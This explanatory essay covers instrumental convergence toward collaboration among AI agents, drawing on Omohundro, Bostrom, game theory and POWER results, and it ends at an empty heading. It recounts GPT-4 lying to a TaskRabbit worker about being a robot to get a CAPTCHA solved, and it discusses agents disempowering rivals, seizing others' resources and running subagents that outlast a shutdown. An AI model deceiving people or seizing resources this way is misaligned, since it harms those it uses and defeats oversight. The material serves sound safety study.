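# Instrumental convergence to collaboration: why agents with narrow tasks work with other agents

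## The argument that other agents are useful for almost any goal

Instrumental convergence to collaboration is the idea that an AI agent with a narrow task will often work with other agents because they can help it finish the task. An agent is a system that has a goal and picks the actions it expects to achieve it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used nearly the same definition in a 2008 lecture, and added that the argument didn't depend on the content of the goal or the design of the system (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009).

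A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, such as completing its assigned task. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. An agent whose final goal is to repair a program may want a faster computer, but only until the program runs. It may want a colleague's notes for the same reason, and so may also want the colleague's help.

The argument that other agents are useful for almost any goal was mostly of interest to philosophers until July 2026, when about 1,200 isolated OpenAI agents, each with its own task, began working together. Judging whether such agents cooperate to complete their own tasks or for some other reason requires knowing what the argument predicts and how good it is.

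### Instrumental convergence

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The standard illustration is a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. It can't win if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stay plugged in. More computing power improves its search for moves, so it has a reason to get more. It also has a use for money. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) suggested that the robot would buy chess books and hire chess tutors.

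Resources are the clearest case because every computation and every physical action uses some space, time, matter and energy. Almost any goal goes better with more of them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the observation into a general thesis. Some instrumental goals are convergent: reaching them would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. From this Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. (Bostrom disliked the word "drive". People file tax returns because not filing brings trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to fill in forms.)

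Even an agent with a small, finite goal can keep finding uses for more resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking takes away nothing else it cares about. The LessWrong wiki article *Instrumental convergence* describes a possible exception, an agent whose goal takes only a bounded effort and which also prefers to have less impact on the world. Such an agent would use only the resources it needed, but someone would have to design it that way deliberately.

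### From resources to other agents

Bostrom discussed five convergent goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, getting better technology and acquiring resources. He did not include getting help from others, but he came close when he remarked that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge.

1. Other agents have things that a given agent lacks or has too little of: knowledge, computing power, access to places and systems, and time.
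2. These things help with most goals.
3. An agent that plans competently will notice that it can get them by asking, paying, helping or directing another agent.
4. It will therefore seek to use other agents, whatever its own goal happens to be.

This argument does not assume that agents like or are loyal to one another. Bostrom pointed out that an intelligent animal from a social species might well be loyal to its group and resent free-riders, who benefit from others' work without contributing. An artificial mind need not care about such things at all, and it does not need a built-in urge to cooperate either. The LessWrong article gives the example of aeroplane passengers, who all have tickets because they wanted to go somewhere, which is no evidence that they enjoy buying tickets.

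*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) already lists "convincing other agents to do what it wants" among the subgoals that would help with many final goals, alongside acquiring resources. It gives two ways to do this, manipulating the other agents and forming coalitions with them. A planner that cares only about its task would choose whichever works better. Omohundro's list of ways to get what others have also ranges from trade to murder.

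Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation, collaboration and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals, and that intelligent systems must therefore become ethical. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts his argument and presents a mathematical model for examining such claims. The model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a score for the state of each one, so its total utility is the sum U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ. What the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it brings there, and its actions may use up or produce resources. If Uᵢ is constant, the agent is indifferent to region i and acts there only to gain resources for use elsewhere. It will do so whenever its actions there produce more than they use up and the surplus improves its score in another region.

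If other agents live in region i, the model predicts that the agent will trade and cooperate with them only as long as this yields more than taking their resources by force or by other means. The LessWrong article makes the same point with prices. A traveller can get to San Francisco by paying one person $20,000 for a ticket, or by paying someone else $400. Collaboration has to be better than the agent's other options, including working alone, and not just better than doing nothing. Waser was probably right that cooperation is very often useful, but the conclusion about ethics does not follow from that. How often cooperation beats the alternatives is a question for game theory.

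Omohundro expected systems to copy themselves and to create proxy agents, partly because several copies might achieve more together than one. He also expected each copy to want to preserve itself, even though the copies would share a goal, because it would be surer of its own commitment to that goal than of the others'.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

A clear example of an AI system seeking help comes from tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The model was trying to get into a website but met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to keep bots out. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around CAPTCHA* (2023) reproduces the steps. The model messaged a freelancer on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for the solution. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted the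 model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the answer.

The model used the worker because the worker had an ability that the model lacked and that helped with the task. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the model cared about the worker, and it lied to get what it needed.

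The testers contributed more to this episode than most retellings suggest. They set the task, asked for the model's reasoning, and wrote some of that reasoning themselves. In the transcript that ARC Evals, the Center's testing team, published, the model later ran into another CAPTCHA on a log-in page and reasoned that it could delegate the problem to another running copy of itself. A researcher replaced this with a hand-written thought that the TaskRabbit worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and let the model continue. A critic, in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, objected that a fair tester would have stopped and tried another run. According to the critic, the model told the lie only between these additional CAPTCHAs, and the page timed out before it could log in. In a later post, *ARC Evals new report*, the testers described the published excerpt as the product of earlier versions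 of their methodology.

The line that the researcher deleted is arguably the most telling part, because it shows that without steering the model had also planned to hand the job to another agent. The plan was poor, since a second copy would have been no better at CAPTCHAs, and the researcher's edit changed whom the model turned to. Still, this is one transcript from a steered test. It shows that a 2023 model could ask someone for what it needed when people had given it a task and a way to reach a worker. The test was not designed to measure how often a model would do so unprompted.

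### Whether "useful" means "will be pursued"

The argument is weakest at its last step, from noticing that other agents are useful to seeking to use them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the same gap in Bostrom's thesis and splits the thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad, who also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught. Most agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one.

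Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but the collaboration argument relies on a much weaker claim. Few values conflict with asking a colleague for a file, so the bank example is a weak objection to the idea that agents will make honest requests and fair trades. It is a much stronger objection when using another agent means deceiving it or drawing it into breaking a rule.

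Two of Thorstad's other points carry over better. The first is about arguments that count possible goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that positions with more options give an agent at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the outcomes. They measured power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many goals it might have. Thorstad replies that we learn almost nothing about any particular agent from such shuffling. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things the person could do multiplies the number of wicked shufflings without making the person more likely to be wicked. Upbringing had already made decent values probable,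 and training plays the same role for an AI system. It could make an agent quick or reluctant to ask for help, whatever most possible agents would do.

Thorstad also doubts that a system with one assigned goal has only that goal. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that this would cause unnecessary harm. This is weak evidence, because what a model says in a chat may differ from what it does in the middle of a task. But the point seems right, and it could make collaboration either more or less likely, because training could also give a system scruples about using other agents, a readiness to help them without getting anything in return, or both.

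The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to earlier papers by Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney asks what we should expect from an agent when we know nothing about its goals. In the model, an agent that reaches position t can bring about any lottery in a set L(t), where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no set of goals, and gives zero probability to an agent that finds all outcomes equally good. The agent then maximises its expected utility.

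- If L(t₂) is a proper subset of L(t₁), the agent is more likely to choose t₁ than t₂. Its best lottery in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so it loses nothing by choosing t₁, and for some goals it gains.
- If L(t₂) lies entirely in the interior of L(t₁), the agent chooses t₁ with probability 1. Whatever its best lottery in t₂ was, from t₁ it can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

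Tarsney suggests that gaining an all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power is close to the situation in the second result, and that free information can only widen an agent's options, since the agent can always ignore it. The same reasoning applies to a willing helper. If the helper uses none of the agent's resources and does no harm, the agent can still do everything it could do alone. Real helpers use some resources and sometimes make mistakes, but an agent with enough to gain would accept some loss or risk.

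An agent can also have this kind of power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

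Tarsney acknowledges that no ranking of positions by power can cover every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An example adapted from the proof shows why. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can choose one of two helpers. A checker can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A specialist can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will choose the checker, who makes success certain, because the specialist leaves the chance of success at 11/12. An agent that wants only one particular outcome will choose the specialist, who gives it a 1/4 chance instead of the checker's 1/9. So we can't predict which helper the agent will choose without knowing its goal. Tarsney expects convergence to predict little in a world of many powerful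 actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney also offers no argument that the goals of real AI agents resemble random draws.

The argument still supports only a presumption that an agent we know nothing else about will take help that is useful and easy to get. Omohundro already conceded that something could override this tendency when he wrote "unless explicitly counteracted". In a trained model, that is most likely to be training.

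### Three claims that need different evidence

The argument contains three claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one of them as evidence for the rest.

The claim that agents can gain from cooperation is about the situations they are in. We can test it by comparing how well agents do with and without help. It can be true even of agents that have never communicated with each other.

The claim that agents will seek cooperation is about how particular agents behave, so the evidence has to come from agents that turn to others without anyone telling them to. A transcript in which a researcher tells the agent to cooperate is weak evidence. Agents might overlook the gains from cooperating, or see them and still hold back, for the kind of reason that stops Thorstad from robbing a bank.

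Watching agents help one another does not settle whether they seek cooperation only as a means, because that is a claim about motive. Instrumental cooperation is working with another agent because it serves one's own goal, and only for as long as it does. Peer altruism is helping another AI agent when doing so harms or does not benefit one's own task. The two can look identical until the benefit of helping changes. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with humans while this yields more digits, and turns on them as soon as it expects to get more digits by destroying them.

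Bostrom also argued that an agent nobody trusts misses out on good deals, so it may have reason to make keeping its word a final goal and to let others verify the change. It would then honour its agreements even when breaking them would serve its other goals better. Cooperation that continues after it stops being useful is no longer strictly instrumental, but it may have begun that way.

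## When working with another agent pays

An agent that has a use for another agent can ignore it, take what it has, trade with it, direct it or help it. Suppose agent A has to repair a program, and agent B has already spent hours on a similar fault. A can work alone, copy B's notes without asking, or offer its own notes in exchange. If B accepts instructions from A, A can tell it to run the tests. A can also help B without asking for anything in return. That serves A's own task if B will be more useful afterwards, or if the two get a joint reward, meaning one they receive together and that depends on what both of them do.

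An agent that cares only about its task will choose whatever raises its chance of success the most. Working with B is the best choice if

g − c − k − q × l > b

All the quantities except q are in percentage points of A's chance of success:

- g is the gain if B does what it agreed to do.
- c is the price, meaning whatever A gives up in return.
- k is the cost of coordinating: finding B, explaining the problem, waiting, checking the answer.
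- q is the probability that B betrays A, and l is what A loses if that happens.
- b is the net gain from A's best alternative (zero if that is simply carrying on alone).

Suppose A has a 20% chance of succeeding alone and a 50% chance with B's notes, so g is 30. Writing up its own notes for B takes time, which lowers A's chance by 4 points, and coordination lowers it by another 6. There is a 10% chance that B will send false notes, which would lower A's chance by 40 points, so q × l is 4. The deal would then gain A 16 points on average. If reading the manual would gain A 10 points, it should make the deal with B. If copying B's notes without asking would gain it 20 points, even after allowing for the risk of getting caught, it should do that instead.

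Probably no AI agent does this calculation. Training could leave a model with habits that give roughly the same answers, or quite different ones. The comparison is mostly useful as a baseline. If an agent keeps helping others when the left-hand side is clearly negative, it has either misjudged the situation or is not acting only for its own task.

### A hundred agents looking for one answer

Suppose 100 agents with different tasks all need the same piece of information, and each has a 1% chance of finding it alone. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so if whoever finds it tells the others, each agent's chance of getting it rises from 1% to about 63%. With ten agents it would be about 10%, and with 300 about 95%.

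The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model may well try the same ideas in the same order. If they match exactly, they all succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 1% however many there are. Talking before the search can also help more than talking after it. If the answer is in exactly one of 100 places and each agent has time to look in one, 100 agents that choose at random will find it about 63% of the time, but they will always find it if they divide the places among themselves first.

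Information is unusually good to share, because an agent that gives it away still has it. An hour of computing time can go to A or to B, but not to both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built this limit into their model of resources, in which an agent can allocate each resource to only one region of the universe at a time. But 99 other agents can use a message that describes a working repair, and so can the sender. What the sender gives up, c, is then little more than the time it takes to write the message. There are exceptions. If the agents are competing for the highest score, helping the others lowers the sender's rank, and a tip about the last free seat on a flight is worthless once someone has acted on it. False information also takes as little effort to send as true information, and every reader has to spend time on it.

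An agent that reads the others' messages but never writes any also has a 63% chance of getting the answer. Its silence lowers everyone else's chance from 63.4% to 63.0% without lowering its own. If every agent did this, each would have only a 1% chance. A narrow task therefore explains why an agent would read messages more easily than why it would write them. An agent that has found the answer gains nothing for its current task by telling 99 others. It needs another reason, which could be that it expects answers in return or that training has made it helpful. Since writing a message takes so little effort, a weak reason may be enough.

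### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the chance of meeting again

The free-rider problem is easiest to analyse with two players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented around 1950, each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. For A and B, cooperating could mean sending useful notes, and defecting could mean taking the other's notes and sending nothing back. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used these payoffs:

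| Points for A | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| A defects | 5 | 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 point by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

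Game theorists call the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect, here 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition means that the players can't do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. Many exchanges between agents don't fit this definition. If an agent loses nothing by sending a message and the agents aren't rivals, T is no bigger than R, so there is no temptation to defect.

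Cooperation can pay even in a true Prisoner's Dilemma if the players may meet again. In a repeated game, each player can reward or punish what the other did earlier. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability w, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

- A player who always cooperates expects 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w) points.
- A player who defects now gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, so it expects 5 + w/(1 − w).

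Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 1/2. At w = 1/2, cooperating and defecting are each worth 6 points. At w = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At w = 1/4, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3. With other payoffs, the threshold for w is (T − R)/(T − P).

A probability of 1/2 means only two meetings on average, but this threshold assumes that the punishment for defecting never ends. Against a more forgiving player, cooperation is worthwhile only if another meeting is more likely. Suppose B copies A's move from the previous round. A can then alternate between defecting and cooperating, scoring 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − w²). Steady cooperation is at least as good as this only if w is 2/3 or more.

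### Axelrod's tournaments and the trench truces

Tit for tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod, a political scientist, ran around 1980. Game theorists submitted 14 programs to the first, and each program played all the others and one that chose at random. Tit for tat was the simplest entry, and it won. The second tournament attracted 62 entries from six countries. All the entrants knew the results of the first, and several had tried to improve on tit for tat, but it won again. In a later summary of the book, Axelrod attributes its success to the fact that it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives afterwards and is easy to understand. It never scores more than the program it is playing against, but it does well overall because it gets so many others to cooperate.

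A lone cooperator among players who always defect does worse than they do, so these results don't explain how cooperation begins. Axelrod argued that a small cluster of cooperators can get started if its members meet each other often enough. At w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players expect 30 points each, a tit-for-tat player expects 9 against a constant defector, and two defectors expect 10 each. Tit for tat therefore does better than the defectors around it if more than one in 21 of its games is with another tit-for-tat player.

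Axelrod's most striking real-world example is the Western Front in the First World War, where soldiers in the trenches often avoided shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same. At any moment a soldier was safer shooting, whatever the other side did, but the same small units faced each other for long periods, so they were in a repeated game. Some truces began at mealtimes, which both sides took at the same hour, and others in weather too bad for fighting. One soldier noted in 1915 that shelling the enemy's ration wagons would be child's play, but that the enemy would do the same in return.

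Headquarters on both sides wanted to end the truces. Courts martial soon ended open agreements, but tacit ones lasted because senior officers could not easily tell whether soldiers were trying to hit anyone. The soldiers also showed that they could retaliate. German snipers would fire at a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and soldiers usually answered a breach with two or three shots for each one fired at them. When a battalion moved out after about eight days, its men explained the arrangements to their replacements. The system collapsed once headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches, because prisoners or casualties proved that a raid had taken place. According to Axelrod, the British command introduced raids mostly to impress its French allies and did not realise that it was destroying the conditions for the truces.

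Axelrod concluded that friendship is "hardly necessary" for cooperation based on reciprocity. The trenches are good evidence for this, since the men had orders to kill each other. Such cooperation requires each player to recognise the other and remember what it did, but it doesn't require foresight, trust or promises. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton pointed out that small fish that clean parasites off larger ones are common on reefs, where animals keep to fixed territories, and apparently unknown in the open sea, where two fish are unlikely to meet twice. Reciprocity can also harm outsiders, as when two firms keep their prices high at their customers' expense.

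But Axelrod also found that the truces became more than a means of staying alive. Once, a salvo landed while British and Saxon soldiers were standing on their parapets. A Saxon shouted an apology, said he hoped no one was hurt, and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod took this as moral regret and suggested that long cooperation had changed the payoffs, so that the two sides had come to care about each other's welfare. Cooperation that begins as a means may turn into something else, which makes motives harder to judge. A language model's weights don't normally change while it works on a task, so a similar change in an AI agent would have to come from what builds up in its working memory or from later training.

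### Last rounds, mistakes and extortion

The threshold of 1/2 applies to players who don't know which meeting will be their last. If both know that round ten is the last, neither has any reason to cooperate in it. Both can predict this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This matters for AI agents because one that shuts down after a single task may know roughly when that will happen. It may still need another agent several times before then, and it often can't tell which time will be the last.

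Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident occurs. Their average falls from 3 points a round to 2.5. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes tit for tat as most vulnerable when such errors occur. The trench soldiers had some protection, because many shots missed and three-for-one retaliation tended to die out. AI agents make mistakes too, and a wrong answer sent in good faith can look just like cheating.

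Tit for tat has done worse in later tournaments. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compared 176 strategies in matches of 200 turns and in a version where 5% of moves went wrong. It repeated the tournaments 50,000 times, and tit for tat never won. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the data from Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the way of deciding the winner and the exact payoffs. These results don't affect the derivation of the threshold, which only concerns whether a player gains by breaking off cooperation with another player who would punish it, but they do mean that we shouldn't expect capable agents to settle on tit for tat in particular.

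*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) recounts that a group from Southampton University won a 2004 tournament, against a field of 233 entries, with programs that worked as a team. A program in such a team can give up points if a teammate gains enough from it, and the winning programs did not use reciprocity. Some people objected that this teamwork went against the spirit of the game, in which the prisoners can't communicate.

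Biologists explain cooperation between relatives in a similar way. Axelrod and Hamilton say that each relative has a part interest in the other's gain, which changes the payoffs. Suppose A counts each of B's points as worth a fraction r of its own. When B cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3r to A and defecting is worth 5, so A will cooperate if r is more than 2/3. When B defects, A will cooperate if r is more than 1/4. So if r is more than 2/3, A cooperates whatever B does, however unlikely they are to meet again. Agents that divide a joint reward equally in effect have r = 1, but copies of one model with separate tasks don't unless they happen to care about each other's tasks.

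Repeated play doesn't guarantee fair terms either. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that let one player fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does (*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* gives a short account). Some of these strategies are extortionate, which *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes as enforcing a difference between the two players' scores. For example, an extortioner can ensure that its average score exceeds 1 point, the score for mutual defection, by three times as much as its partner's does. If the partner cooperates in every round, the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73 points, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. The partner averages 1.91, which is still better than the 1 point from mutual defection,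 so a partner that only wants points will put up with this.

People also tolerate extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. In long games where people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs scored more than the generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. So frequent cooperation in a group of agents doesn't show that all of them are doing well.

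### Trading and taking

Trade can help even an agent that is better than its partner at everything. Suppose A and B each have 18 hours, and each wants to finish as many tested repairs as possible. A needs 1 hour for a repair and 2 hours for a test, while B needs 6 hours for a repair and 3 for a test. Working alone, A finishes 6 tested repairs and B finishes 2.

But A could make two repairs in the time it takes to make a test, while B could make only half a repair in the time it needs for one. This gives B a comparative advantage in tests. Suppose B makes only tests and finishes 6, while A makes 10 repairs and 4 tests. If A then trades 3 repairs for 3 of B's tests, A ends up with 7 pairs and B with 3, so each gains a pair. The deal isn't worthwhile for A if finding B and agreeing on terms takes longer than the 3 hours A needs to make a pair itself.

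J. Storrs Hall suggested in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to collect gains of this kind. Comparative advantage makes trade better than working alone, but we calculated the gains by assuming that B keeps its machine. If A could take that machine and run itself on it, A would have 36 hours instead of 18 and could finish 12 pairs, while B would get nothing. Even if seizing the machine used up almost 15 of those hours, A would still do better than the 7 pairs it gets from trade.

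Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same objection to Hall as to Waser. They accept that trade may be the easiest way to get resources from humans, as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also prove that an agent that cares a little about a region may still interfere with it. If what happens in the region can change the agent's total score by at most Δu, and the region's resources would gain it more than Δu elsewhere, then every optimal plan interferes with the region. In a small example, the agent wants to turn zeros into ones and has to destroy bits to get the energy. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, it destroys all the bits, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about.

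The model seems to be a sound guide to how one very strong agent would treat much weaker ones, but it's less helpful for agents of roughly equal strength. It accounts for other agents only by assuming that the main agent can already predict the results of its actions in the places where those agents live. Equals can resist, retaliate or refuse to deal again, which makes taking from them less worthwhile. Information is a special case here too, because B still has its notes after A copies them without asking. But B may then decide not to write more notes for A to copy.

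Directing another agent may take less effort than trading with other agents or taking their resources. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists subagents among the less obvious safety problems. An agent might create them to help with its task, for instance by running copies of itself on other machines. It doesn't have to offer a copy with the same goal anything in return, so most of the effort goes into giving instructions and checking the work. Everitt and colleagues worry that subagents might carry on after someone has shut down the original.

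Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives a different reason for taking power from others: they might get in the way. Some person, company or other AI system is likely to work against an agent with a very specific objective, so it may be rational for the agent to remove their ability to act. Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended, so that more is always better, will try to disempower others in almost all cases. He also conjectures that powerful agents that are uncertain about their objectives will leave others alone unless they threaten a wide range of objectives.

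Eckersley did not prove either conjecture. The first also doesn't cover every agent with a narrow goal. "Pass this test" is narrow but not open-ended, and an agent pursuing it may have no serious rivals. Eckersley thinks the endless checking Bostrom expected even from agents with bounded goals is probably easy to avoid by rounding off the agent's estimate of its chance of success, or by adding a small penalty for each extra action. Whether others are a danger or a help also depends on how much their goals conflict with the agent's, which researchers have studied with POWER, the measure Turner and colleagues used in their proof.

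Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to the idea of an agent with one fixed objective, because no agent could list every obstacle to making paperclips, let alone work out how to remove each one. Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they choose steps that are plausible in context, based on what they learned from human writing, and turning people into paperclips isn't one of those steps. This is a good argument against an agent that tries to remove every conceivable obstacle, but an agent can notice a particular rival without a complete list. The argument also applies less well to models trained to finish tasks by trial and error, because such training rewards whatever works. If Heylighen is right, though, models will often cooperate for a simpler reason than the one in the inequality, which is that people in the texts they learned from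 usually ask colleagues for help.

### Becoming a better partner

Axelrod left out enforceable promises because many real situations don't allow them. Where they are possible, two strangers can cooperate even if they will meet only once. Suppose each leaves a deposit of 3 points with a third party and loses it if they defect. Defecting against a cooperator now gives 2 points instead of 5, and defecting against a defector gives −2 instead of 1. Cooperating gives 3 and 0, so it is better in both cases. An agent that only wants points has good reason to agree to the deposits, because it can expect 3 points with them and only 1 without.

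An agent can also change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, as Bostrom and later Everitt and colleagues mention. This works only if other agents can tell that the change is real. Computer scientists have studied an extreme case, in which each player is a program that can read the other's code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a program called IsMeBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two IsMeBots cooperate even in a single round, and neither programmer could do better by submitting a different program. But the arrangement is very fragile. If someone adds a comment to one of the programs, the two defect against each other, even though comments don't affect how a program runs.

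*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) looked for a sturdier solution in provability logic, the study of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. One program of this kind is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the answer:

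1. Let X be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there is a proof of X, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so X will be true. The formal system can prove this much from FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X.
4. Both FairBots therefore find a proof of X, and both cooperate.

Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. When two FairBots play each other, neither player can gain by switching to a different program, because the remaining FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it, and those can't get more than 3 points.

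It is far harder to prove how a large neural network will behave than to prove how a short program like IsMeBot will. Two instances of one model, each a running copy with its own task and working memory, are a little like a pair of IsMeBots, because each may expect the other to reason as it does. But giving them different instructions could easily undermine that expectation, just as adding a comment to one IsMeBot's code stops the pair from cooperating.

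### Conditions to check in each case

An agent that cares only about its own task should cooperate with another agent when the conditions below hold. If agents cooperate when several of these conditions clearly don't hold, their own tasks probably don't explain the cooperation.

- The other agent has something useful that this agent lacks, or is searching in a different way.
- The gain is greater than the price, the cost of coordinating and the risk of betrayal.
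- No alternative is better, including working alone and taking what the other has.
- One agent's success doesn't come at the other's expense.
- The agents can reach and recognise each other, and can tell good help from bad.
- Betrayal or free-riding would cost the agent something later, or a commitment or joint reward removes the temptation. If helping costs almost nothing, a small prospect of return is enough.

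## Simulated worlds in which others are rivals or partners

Agents in a small simulated world pursue only what the researchers reward. They have had no upbringing and read nothing that could teach them about teamwork, so if one treats another as a partner or a rival, the explanation must lie in the world, the rewards or how it learned.

### POWER

The proof that positions with more options usually give an agent more power comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared in its final form in 2021. Their measure, POWER, is in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by γ, a number between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted, and one with γ near 1 plans far ahead.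 The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The average is over many goals the agent might have, each with different rewards for the states. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front turns the total into something like a reward per step.

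Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average. With three states to choose from it is 3/4, and with ten it is 10/11. Each added option raises POWER, but by less than the one before.

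This model has only one agent, and any others are part of its environment. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Their theorems cover only agents that act optimally in finite environments.

The results also depend on what counts as a separate state. Thorstad imagines replacing the state in which an agent is shut down with a large network of states in which it only counts sheep. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most goals would now favour entering that network. A sensible agent would surely see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, but if so, we can't learn much from counting states in the original problem either.

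In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos extended the measure to several players. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if it made the best response to what the others are doing. In Stavrianos's example of a team project, you have the most POWER if your teammates carry out all your wishes and the least if they sabotage everything you do. Usually their goals partly overlap with yours.

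In pure rivalry, the players' rewards always add up to the same constant. Stavrianos proved that their POWER then adds up to at least that constant, and to exactly that constant only if everyone is already making the best reply. In chess, suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss is worth 0, and a draw counts as a win for Black. Two beginners who blunder constantly could each win by playing well against the other's blunders, so their POWER adds up to 2. For two perfect players, it adds up to 1. So total POWER among rivals shrinks as they get better. Stavrianos suspected that no similar effect occurs when all players have identical rewards, and *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* treats the two cases as opposite ends of a range.

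### Two agents on a grid

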